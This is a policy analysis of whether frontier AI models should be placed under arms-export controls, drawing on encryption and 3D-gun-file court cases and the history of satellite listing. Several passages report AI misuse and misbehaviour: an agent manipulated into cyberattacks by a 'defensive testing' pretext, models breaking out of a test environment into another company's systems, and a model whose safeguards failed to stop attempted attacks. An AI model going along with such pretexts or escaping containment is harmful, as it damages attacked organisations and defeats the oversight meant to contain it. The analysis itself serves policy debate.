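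Stealing a model's weights is the most damaging way for a rival to acquire AI, because it gives the rival the whole model at once. A listing would do little to prevent it. ITAR's limits on foreign staff would reduce the number of people able to copy the weights, but a spy service can recruit a citizen or break in remotely. A rival government could then run the stolen model without much difficulty. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 2.8 terabytes if each weight occupies one byte. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 35 of them could hold it. A government could obtain that many, though it would need far more to run thousands of copies.

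A rival can also use an American model through an API without possessing it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 organisations, in a campaign the company detected in September 2025. The group got the agent to do this by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

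A listing that covered API access would narrow this route by making developers check who their customers are, but it would not close the route, because people who deceive a model about their purpose will also lie about their identity. Resellers create another gap. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites reports that customers in China reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI nominally barred the region.

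**Training on a model's outputs.** A developer can send a strong model many thousands of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, a technique called distillation. Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained its R1 model on Western models' outputs. They cite no evidence for this and disclose that an Anthropic model wrote most of the section containing the claim, but the claim is plausible.

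The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's uneven results. American models with their safeguards on refuse many requests for attack code, so a model trained on their answers would have seen few good examples of it. CAISI and AISI did not test this explanation.

A listing would make it harder to open large numbers of accounts, which would narrow this route as it would ordinary API use. The best reply to Graylin and Rosenwasser is that if Chinese developers rely partly on American models' answers, their progress depends partly on American policy. Cutting off access could then widen the gap, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

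**Independent development.** Chinese companies can also build powerful models with their own researchers, data and computers. A listing would do little to stop this, though it would keep some unpublished American know-how from foreign employees. Chip controls affect independent development far more, because developers need chips in large quantities.

Dodge and Hochberg therefore want strict controls on the whole supply chain, from chips and chipmaking tools to cloud access and software. They agree with R Street that chokepoints matter, but conclude that the United States should use the ones it has. They cite estimates that these advantages will last five to ten years, and admit that current enforcement has gaps. Their argument supports the Commerce Department's chip rules more than it supports a munitions licence for models.

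### What a few months are worth

Supporters of controls can accept that rivals will catch up and still want to delay them. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for those defending computer systems. If a software company uses Mythos to find a flaw in May and its customers install the fix by July, an attacker who gets a similar model in September cannot use that flaw against them.

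But the gap AISI measured existed without a munitions listing, so the benefit of a listing would be only what it added. It could keep some foreign attackers from using the American model during those months, and it might lengthen the gap by making distillation harder. It could also delay foreign defenders who need the model, which would waste some of that time. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, even a long delay would help only the organisations able to keep up.

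Another reply is that a dangerous capability may deserve control even if others already have it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes a "capability-based" approach, in which it is enough that a model has a sensitive ability. Hoefer contrasts this with an "incremental-risk" approach, in which officials control a model only if it lets an adversary do materially more than it could with what is available elsewhere.

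Hoefer takes the capability-based approach seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is unique may mean acting too late. The approach is also easier to administer, since officials do not have to track every model in the world. Its weakness is breadth, because nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive.

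ITAR's test for designating an item is closer to the capability-based approach, while the Commerce Department's test for emerging technologies is closer to the incremental-risk approach. A Chinese model as good as Mythos would therefore weaken the case for a Commerce control more than the case for a munitions listing.

The argument about irreversible harm is strong for model weights but weaker for API access. A developer can cut off API access as soon as evidence of danger appears, although that would not undo earlier attacks.

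### A law written for AI

Graylin and Rosenwasser want the United States to keep its models open to the world and regulate them at home. In response to fears that this would give China the lead, they say that China already regulates its own developers. A company there must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the public, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. A fast-moving industry can therefore operate under review before release, but the review does not necessarily catch dangerous abilities. Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, came from a company subject to those rules.

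Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar for the United States in a June 2026 essay. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that he endorsed mandatory tests before release, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and said the government should be able to block unsafe models. Such a law would differ from an arms licence in what triggers it and what officials examine.

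| | Arms licence | Law requiring tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Export or access by a foreign person | Release to the public, including Americans |
| Main question | Who will receive the model, and why? | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? |
| Use by an American criminal at home | Not restricted | Less dangerous if testing improves the safeguards |
| Sale of an approved model to China | Policy of denial | Allowed unless a separate export rule forbids it |
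| Chinese open-weight models | Outside its reach | Could restrict companies offering them in the US, but not every download |

A statute could also address Rozenshtein's complaint that the June letter contained no standard. Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers. But no published rule states which test results lead to which restrictions.

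Some opponents of export licensing also oppose a domestic licence. R Street notes that President Trump's executive order on AI, issued shortly before the Anthropic letter, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or approval before release. It criticises the letter for imposing such a system anyway. R Street wants predictable rules, but would probably see compulsory approval as another obstacle for American developers.

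A law that applied only when a company released a model would also miss some serious risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The break-in did not depend on a foreign customer or a public release, so neither an arms licence nor a release permit would necessarily have prevented it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too little attention to how companies deploy and contain their models. To address that risk, Congress would have to regulate how developers test powerful models in their own laboratories.

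## Would a listing violate freedom of speech? Encryption, gun files and model weights

Courts ordinarily cannot review what the State Department puts on the Munitions List, but they do hear claims under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A developer fighting a listing would therefore probably argue that its model weights are speech. Cryptographers made that argument about their software in the 1990s, and a Texas company has made it since 2015 about files for 3D-printed guns, but neither got a clear answer from the courts.

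### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies have long relied on breaking other countries' codes, and in the 1990s the Munitions List covered most software that could keep information secret. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, quotes a State Department official's explanation that the spread of such products would make it easier for foreign targets to hide information from the United States.

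Daniel Bernstein came up against this rule as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had described his encryption method, Snuffle, in a paper, in two computer programs and later in plain English instructions. He asked the State Department whether he could publish them. It replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" any of the three.

Export controls could depend on the medium as well as the content. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the source code of several encryption programs. The department let him export the book but classified a disk containing the same code as a defense article. In 1997 supporters of the email encryption program PGP used this distinction by printing its source code in books, shipping them to Europe and scanning the pages back into a computer.

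### Export-grade products and lost sales

American software companies could get export approval much more easily if they weakened their encryption. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys and offered most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values. An attacker who could try all of them in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

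In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in about eight days, using spare time on other people's computers. Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys abroad, but its maker let the National Security Agency read 24 of the bits, so the agency had to work out only the other 40.

The weak versions also harmed Americans long after the rules had changed. Many web servers and browsers kept the old export-grade option for compatibility. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick both ends of a connection into using it, then break the key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing time. The vulnerable sites included the National Security Agency's public website.

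A National Research Council committee estimated in 1996 that the export controls led to at least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast in 1998 that they would cost the economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The larger figures depend on guesses about what foreigners would otherwise have bought. The evidence that foreign competitors existed is firmer. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods.

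At the end of 1996, after years of complaints from software companies, President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to Commerce. Companies still needed licences for strong products, and Clinton's order let Commerce ignore the existence of foreign equivalents. Commerce gave up most of these controls in January 2000. It let companies export retail encryption of any strength after one technical review, and let programmers post public source code if they notified the government.

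### Permission before speaking

A prior restraint is an official order not to say something, or a requirement to get permission before saying it. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after the fact. Fletcher gives two reasons: some people will keep quiet rather than apply for permission, and an official applying a vague standard can refuse a speaker he dislikes without admitting why.

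Courts very rarely let the government stop a publication outright. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let it stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper printed similar information.

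Licensing systems are easier to defend, if they have safeguards. Mark and Scher list four that courts have required:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The Supreme Court demands less of a system that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, such as permits for events in a public park, but it still requires definite standards for officials to follow.

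ITAR has few of these safeguards. Officials can refuse a licence on broad grounds of foreign policy or national security, the State Department's 60-day target does not bind it, and the applicant has to make the case for approval. As early as 1978, the Justice Department advised the White House that requiring private scientists to get an ITAR licence before publishing their ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional. The lack of safeguards matters much more when somebody wants to publish than when the State Department licenses a shipment to one customer.

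### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In 1996 a district judge rejected Karn's free-speech claim. The judge assumed that the source code on the disk was speech, but found that the State Department controlled it because it could encrypt messages, not because of any idea it expressed. The judge therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule need only serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and deferred to the government on the danger. Clinton moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department before the appeal was decided, so no higher court ruled on the question.

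In Bernstein's case, the district court held ITAR's encryption rules unconstitutional in 1996 and Commerce's replacement rules unconstitutional in 1997. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state their methods exactly and let colleagues test them, so the code was expression, at least as people in that field used it.

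She then found that Commerce's licensing system lacked the required safeguards. Officials judged each application by whether it was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard that could justify almost any decision. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the case to the President. Applicants could not challenge the decision in court. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought encryption code was a tool for scrambling messages, even if professors also used it to explain their work.

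Fletcher's ruling does not bind any court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed its rules, and the court sent the case back in 2000 without deciding it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 the district judge held that he no longer had standing to sue. The government could end a case about model weights the same way, by loosening the control before an appeals court ruled.

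*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding only in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs online to show students how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. It also said that courts should consider what code can do when deciding how far the government may restrict it. The court chose intermediate scrutiny and left the lower court to apply it, so it did not rule that the export rules were invalid.

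A year later the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit extended protection to object code that one programmer sends to another. But it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. A developer relying on these cases might therefore lose even after establishing that weights are speech.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator in May 2013. Within days the State Department told it to take them down until DDTC had decided whether they were technical data. The company obeyed and filed commodity jurisdiction requests. It waited about two years for an answer and sued in 2015. The department argued that posting the files online was itself an export, so the exclusion for public information did not cover files published without approval.

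The company asked for a temporary order allowing it to publish while the case continued. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused in 2016, reasoning that nobody could recall the files once they were online, whereas the company could publish later if it won. The court did not decide whether the files were speech, so Popular Science's headline, *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*, overstated the result.

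The Trump administration settled in June 2018, agreeing to let the company publish, to take such files off the Munitions List and to pay nearly $40,000 of the company's legal costs. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement days after it took effect. In 2019 the judge set aside the State Department's temporary change to the list because the department had not properly explained why it no longer considered the files dangerous.

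In 2020 the government moved export controls on most civilian firearms from the State Department to the Commerce Department, although litigation kept the gun files under State until 2021. Commerce generally doesn't control published information, but it made an exception for files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. These files need a licence even if someone has already posted them online. Commerce could try a similar exception for published weights, arguing that a computer can run them immediately.

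The question of whether code is speech returned to court after New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute printable-gun files to people in the state who lack a manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group sued, arguing that all computer code is speech. In February 2026 a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit rejected that argument in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, in an opinion by Judge Krause (2026). The Third Circuit covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.

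Krause held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score cannot make a machine carry out a task. She noted that nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank, even if doing so might be a good way to teach someone how. She thought a closer comparison was navigational charts, which courts have treated as technical tools despite the information in them.

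Under Krause's test, a court has to consider the form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lacked those facts. The company had declined an invitation to add them, so the court never decided whether its files were speech or whether New Jersey's law was a prior restraint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting code, provided judges found the code expressive. But the test is a setback for companies that had relied on *Junger*, because they would first have to prove that their code is expressive.

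Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to reverse Krause's ruling. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers Blackman and Flores (2026) argue that code's practical function should affect how strictly the government may regulate it, not whether the First Amendment applies. They say the Third Circuit is the first appeals court to depart from a consensus of 25 years. A Florida district court adopted Krause's test within two weeks of the ruling.

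New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition, but it filed its opposition on 25 November after the justices asked for a response. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision as of 2 December. If the court takes the case, it could settle the main disagreement over weights, or decide only the petition's other question, whether the case belongs in Texas.

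### Whether weights are speech

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, but not the weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable languages and discuss them with one another, whereas nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights serve as instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein (2024) draws the same contrast between source code and weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

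In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher of the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether object code is protected, because she had no evidence about how people used it. Mark and Scher are therefore mistaken when they support their view by saying the court refused to protect it. The Second Circuit later protected object code when programmers use it to communicate with each other. Mark and Scher's argument that weights are unreadable still has force, but *Bernstein* does not support it.

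The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the Commerce Department comes closest to defending protection for weights. It argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, said more cautiously that the government might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. Neither position requires a court to strike down every control.

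A defender of full protection could add that researchers learn from weights. They study how a model represents a fact or a language, change some of the numbers, and publish the altered model so that others can check the result. That resembles what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. Blackman and Flores' argument for gun files would also support protection, since weights do nothing until someone loads them into other software and runs it.

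The case for full protection would cover too much. Nearly any digital file can teach an expert something, even a computer virus, and Krause pointed out that laws against spreading destructive viruses are not automatically unconstitutional. The argument for protecting particular uses of weights is better, and Krause's test shows how much the use could matter.

| Factor in Krause's test | A laboratory posts weights with a research paper | A company sells weights to a foreign bank |
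|---|---|---|
| Form | Numbers that nobody can read like source code | The same |
| Use | Other researchers examine and alter the model | The bank's computers run it |
| Who communicates with whom | Researchers with other researchers | Mainly the company with the bank's machines |
| Purpose | To share a finding and let people run the model | To supply a working product |
| What the weights communicate | Evidence for the paper's claims | Little that the bank's staff would read |

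Vagle leaves open whether weights are speech, but thinks any system that licenses them should include First Amendment protections either way. That is the more prudent reading of the cases, because no appeals court has ruled on weights and those that have ruled on code disagree with one another. Mark and Scher also advise policymakers to assume a high level of protection. Setting deadlines and publishing its standards would burden the government little, even if a court later decided that weights are not speech. A court that decided they are speech could strike down the whole system if it lacked these safeguards.

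### Publishing open weights

A developer that wants to publish its weights would have the strongest claim, because a licence requirement would stop it from addressing the general public. Suppose an American university trained a model that exceeded the State Department's threshold and wanted to post the weights with a paper. If the department applied the position it took against Defense Distributed, the university would need a licence first. If the department refused one, the university could not post the weights on an open website, even for American readers.

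The government would argue, as Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* does, that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights targets what the weights do rather than what they express. Courts have accepted that reasoning even for source code, which expresses far more than weights do. A threshold based on training compute would fit this argument well, since the number of operations does not depend on anyone's opinions. A capability threshold would also fit, provided the tests measured abilities such as breaking into computers and not the model's political answers.

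If a court accepted that argument, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the restriction would do some good, so foreign availability would matter constitutionally as well as practically. The government would struggle to justify blocking the university's model if a Chinese laboratory had already posted one just as capable. It might succeed if the American model could carry out attacks that no published model could, as was true of the best closed models in the July 2026 tests.

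The department could also make its rule easier to defend by leaving the university a way to reach Americans. Defense Distributed now screens people before sending them files and excludes anyone outside the United States. An AI developer could do the same with weights, although a single recipient could repost them for everyone. Screening would also prevent researchers from examining the model anonymously.

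Even a justified restriction would need a fair procedure. A licence requirement for publishing weights would be much more likely to survive a court challenge if the State Department had to decide within a fixed period, such as 30 days, under a published test, and had to prove the danger to a judge in order to refuse. The department could adopt a deadline and a test by regulation. Congress would probably have to provide the court procedure, because the present Act leaves these decisions almost entirely to officials.

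### Sending weights to one foreign buyer

The government has a much stronger case for restricting weights that a company sends privately to a foreign customer. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of an engineer in California who had tried to send naval technical data to China. The court held that ITAR's controls on technical data serve an important security interest and do not target anyone's ideas. A challenge from Anthropic or OpenAI in that circuit would have to overcome this decision.

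An older Ninth Circuit case, *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), offers a developer some help. A company had shared a manufacturing technique with a French firm without a licence. The technique had both civilian and missile uses. To avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, the court read the law as covering such information only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended it for a weapon, and it ordered a new trial.

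A developer selling a general-purpose model to a Frankfurt bank could rely on *Edler*, because the developer would have no reason to expect the bank to build weapons. The State Department could reply that *Edler* concerned know-how related to a listed item, while here the model itself would be listed. That reply is reasonable, but it would be stronger for an entry covering military planning models than for one covering every large model.

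Mark and Scher also point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two organisations the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such help without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. The decision would help the government defend a ban on supplying weights to a hostile army, but it has little bearing on supplying them to a bank in an allied country.

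### Answering a foreign user's prompt

A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do, since they are usually ordinary sentences, but it is harder to say whose rights a restriction would violate. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI system is not a protected speaker, so its output is not protected speech. He accepts that the First Amendment still gives some protection, though weaker, to tools that help people speak or listen. Mark and Scher focus more on the human user, and think courts would probably treat text someone produces with a model as an amplified form of that person's own speech.

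A foreign user's First Amendment rights depend on where the user is. An Indian engineer living in California has them, but a French student using an American chatbot from Lyon does not, because the Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside the United States generally have none. A rule that treated both as foreign persons, as Commerce's June 2026 order did, would be easier to challenge over the engineer's access than over the student's.

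The developer might also claim that the model's answers are its own speech, because it trained the model to follow values it chose. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company can express itself by choosing which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if a company left the choice to an AI system. The developer's claim would be stronger for a refusal it deliberately trained into the model than for an unexpected answer about rocket fuel.

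A broad ban on access would be harder to justify than a filter for dangerous answers, because it would also stop a student from getting help with an essay. But a filter restricts answers by subject, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such rules, which means the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. Mark and Scher think a rule against instructions for biological weapons could pass, especially if it defined the forbidden information as precisely as developers' own safety policies do. A rule against everything related to aerospace would almost certainly fail.

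## What happened when commercial satellites were on the list

From March 1999 until 2014, ITAR covered the communications satellites that American companies sold to broadcasters and telephone operators, and their parts. Encryption software also spent years on the Munitions List, but satellites offer better evidence of the burden a listing places on companies, because the US government twice surveyed the companies that made them.

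### How a rocket failure put satellites on the list

In 1996 the Clinton administration moved the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department to make them easier to export. That February, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket failed just after launch and crashed into a nearby village, according to New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap*. The rocket was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite from the American company Space Systems/Loral. Long March failures had already destroyed two satellites from another American company, Hughes, in 1992 and 1995.

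Engineers from Loral and Hughes reviewed China's explanation of the 1996 failure and disagreed with it. They identified two other possible causes and recommended more tests. The Defense Department concluded that this review very likely led China to the real fault, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study of the American space industry. The advice mattered because space rockets and long-range missiles use much of the same technology.

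The Defense Department also concluded that the two companies had provided a defense service without a licence. ITAR therefore already prohibited what the engineers had done, whichever department licensed the satellite. Congress nevertheless passed a defence law in 1998 that put all satellites, with their related parts and technology, on the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. The law also took away the President's power to remove them.

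The same law required the government to monitor American companies' dealings with foreign launch providers. The companies had to pay for the monitoring unless the launch took place in a NATO country or another major allied country.

Chao (2009), who had co-chaired a study of the controls, told Congress that once a satellite was listed as a munition, every part of it was too, down to a simple bolt. People involved in drafting the law said they had not meant the controls to reach that far.

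### The partial return to Commerce

Congress asked the Defense and State departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the list. Their 2012 report, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*, recommended giving the decision about whether to remove them back to the President, and Congress did so in early 2013.

Defense Department officials then reviewed each type of item. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), an item stayed on the list if it was inherently military, or if it provided a critical military or intelligence advantage and was almost exclusively available from the United States. This review therefore considered foreign availability, unlike the State Department's ordinary test for listing an item.

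In 2014 commercial communications satellites, less powerful imaging satellites, planetary probes and hundreds of thousands of individual parts moved to the Commerce Control List. Many of these items could then be exported to NATO members and other close allies without a separate licence. Spy satellites, high-performance imaging satellites and 16 critical technologies stayed under ITAR. The 2013 law also required Commerce to follow a policy of denying licences for China, so the move did not reopen the Chinese market.

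The government has since loosened the rules further, but slowly. In 2024 Commerce dropped licence requirements for certain spacecraft items going to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Revisions to Space-Related Export Controls*. The State and Commerce departments proposed broader changes the same year. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, a commentary by a former White House space official, says companies criticised the State Department's draft for ignoring what foreign competitors already sold. In August 2026 the White House told both departments to update their controls on space transport within 120 days, or by about 18 December.

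### Four attempts to measure the cost

The Air Force Research Laboratory carried out its 2007 study at the Defense Department's direction. The Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to 274 companies and business units in the space industry and received 202 usable replies.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published its study in 2008. Young (2009), another co-chair, told Congress that the working group had interviewed officials, foreign governments and companies such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The group took its survey data from the 2007 study, so the two studies should not count as independent evidence. Several members were current or former executives of satellite and component makers, and others had worked in the Defense and State departments. Neither Young nor Chao named the study's funder in their testimony.

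The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents manufacturers, published its own report in January 2012. SpaceNews reported that only 20 member companies had answered the AIA's survey. In 2014 the Commerce Department published the results of a far larger, compulsory survey requested by the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

| Study | Replies or sources | US share of satellite manufacturing | Reported lost sales |
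|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory, 2007 | 202 companies and business units | Fell from 63 per cent (1996–98) to 42 per cent (2002–06) | $2.35 billion over 2003–06 |
| CSIS, 2008 | Interviews and the 2007 survey | "Steadily declining" | Relied on the 2007 survey |
| AIA, 2012 | 20 member companies | Fell from 65 per cent to as low as 30 per cent | $21 billion over 1999–2009 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014 | 3,780 organisations, of which 995 used export licensing | Repeated the 2007 study's finding | $988 million to $2 billion over 2009–12 |

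The fall in market share looks smaller when satellites are counted instead of revenue. The 63 and 42 per cent in the 2007 study are shares of the revenue from making satellites, including those for governments. The Air Force Research Laboratory also counted commercial communications satellites launched, and the American share of those fell from 84 per cent in 1994–98 to 65 per cent in 2002–06. But the earlier period included large fleets of small satellites in low orbits, such as Iridium's, and American companies had built most of them. Without those fleets, the American share fell from 72 to 62 per cent.

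The years before 1999 are also an imperfect baseline, because the State Department still licensed communications satellites in 1994 and 1995. American companies won part of their high share under its rules.

The $2.35 billion in lost sales equals about 17 per cent of the surveyed companies' foreign sales in those years, but only about 1 per cent of their total sales. The figure comes from the companies' own estimates, and they may have blamed regulations for contracts they lost on price. But it leaves out contracts for which foreign buyers never asked an American company to bid.

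AIA's estimate is more than three times as high per year, at $1.9 billion. If American companies would have kept 63 per cent of the market without ITAR, the 2007 study's revenue figures imply that they lost about $14.3 billion from 1999 to 2006, or $1.8 billion a year. An estimate as large as AIA's therefore implies that the controls caused nearly the whole decline.

AIA also put job losses at about 9,000 direct jobs a year. SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA* reports the association's figure as 27,893 a year, which may include jobs at suppliers and other businesses.

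The 2014 survey covered far more organisations than the 2007 one and included losses from Commerce's rules as well as ITAR, but its estimate of annual losses was lower, at between $247 million and $500 million. Respondents chose from dollar ranges instead of giving exact amounts, so the lower estimate does not show that losses had fallen. About 35 per cent of the organisations that used export licensing reported lost sales, and most of those had lost less than $2 million over four years.

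Complying with the rules cost the companies in the 2007 survey about $49 million a year in total, mostly for salaries and lawyers. The 2014 report gives no equivalent figure. Compliance costs equalled about 1 per cent of foreign sales at the companies that sold finished satellites and services, but nearly 8 per cent at the makers of simpler parts and materials.

Delays did more damage than refusals, which did little because the State Department denied only about 1 per cent of applications. A company could not start technical discussions with a foreign customer until it had a technical assistance agreement, and the average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

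The surveyed companies' total space sales still rose by 44 per cent between 2003 and 2006, and their space workforce grew by 22 per cent, helped by strong domestic demand. The controls mainly hurt exports and the smaller companies that depended on exporting.

### How "ITAR-free" satellites took orders from American suppliers

European manufacturers found they could sell a satellite more easily if it contained no American parts. The see-through rule gave the State Department a say over where any satellite with a listed component went, including which country's rocket launched it. A satellite without such parts needed no American approval, and its makers advertised it as "ITAR-free".

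One advantage of ITAR-free satellites was that they could be launched on Chinese rockets. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes a satellite for the European operator Eutelsat that contained no American components and was due to launch on a Long March rocket in 2010. China charged up to 40 per cent less for launches than its Western competitors. Thales Alenia Space, a French and Italian company, also sold ITAR-free satellites to customers in China, which American companies could not do.

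ITAR-free marketing is known to have decided only a few sales of whole satellites. Robert Dickman, who then ran the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, knew of six, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009). He thought the companies that supplied parts suffered more. The big American satellite makers had enough government work to absorb lost exports, but many of their suppliers did not.

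A component maker could lose business without ever bidding for it. For example, a year-long European Space Agency study of ITAR's effects reportedly led to the redesign of a star tracker, a camera used to determine which way a satellite is pointing. The new version used French parts instead of American ones. One mid-sized American company told AIA that it lost $500,000 to $2 million in potential sales each time someone built an ITAR-free satellite. Foreign suppliers could then sell their new parts in the United States too.

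In the 2014 survey, 336 American organisations said they had chosen not to export products or services because ITAR covered them. One large company turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it could not tell whether they were controlled. Another 128 respondents said that export controls had helped to create foreign competitors, and 19 had moved production or research abroad. One very large company kept a full production line in France to serve customers outside the United States.

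Some of this caution came from misunderstanding. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that some respondents confused its own rules with ITAR or wrongly assumed that officials would refuse a licence. Complicated rules can therefore cost companies sales even when those rules permit the export.

### Other reasons for the fall in US share

American companies might have lost ground even without the listing. The telecoms boom of the late 1990s ended in a slump, and Chao told Congress that the industry still had more capacity than work several years later. But a drop in total demand cannot by itself explain why the American share fell. According to the 2007 study, worldwide revenue from making satellites averaged $10.4 billion a year in 1996–98 and $10.2 billion in 2002–06, while American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion. The end of the boom does explain some of that fall, because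 American companies had built most of the low-orbit fleets and those orders ended.

European industrial policy is probably a larger part of the explanation. European governments invested directly in their companies' commercial satellite business, while the US government mainly bought satellites for its own use. European companies introduced three new standard satellite designs between 2002 and 2006, but American companies had introduced none since 1999. In the 2007 survey, US export controls made up 58 per cent of the answers about barriers to foreign markets, and foreign buyers' preference for their own countries' products made up 16 per cent.

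The effects of ITAR and European industrial policy are hard to separate. European governments wanted their own satellite industry anyway, but ITAR gave them another reason to pay for one and brought their companies customers who wanted to avoid American rules.

Rockets offer a comparison because ITAR covered them both before and after 1999. The American share of the international commercial launch market still fell from 40 per cent in 1996–2000 to 20 per cent in 2002–06. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributed the fall mainly to price competition and the end of the low-orbit boom. American space companies could therefore lose a lot of business without a change in their export rules. The comparison is limited because launching satellites is a different business from making them.

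A better study would compare the satellite industry with a similar American industry that had stayed under Commerce and faced the same European competition. Neither government survey made this comparison. The 2007 study compared periods before and after the change, and the 2014 study relied on what companies thought they had lost. This evidence is enough to conclude that some companies lost sales because of the listing and that it encouraged foreign substitutes, but not to determine how much of the fall in market share it caused.

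### What the controls protected

The listing was meant to protect national security, so lost sales alone do not show that it was a mistake. In a 2012 report, the Departments of Defense and State concluded that keeping widely available satellites on the list provided "no noticeable benefit to national security". The administration already wanted to relax export controls, and the report included its draft rules. But both departments were responsible for military risk, and the Defense Department had little reason to favour satellite makers over its own forces.

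The departments still saw some risk in the satellites. A country with little experience in space could use them to build basic military communications, take pictures from orbit or jam other countries' satellites. But it could buy similar equipment elsewhere, so an American refusal would not stop it. The departments added that when a buyer avoided American parts, Washington knew less about what the buyer was building. They thought Commerce licences could manage the remaining risk.

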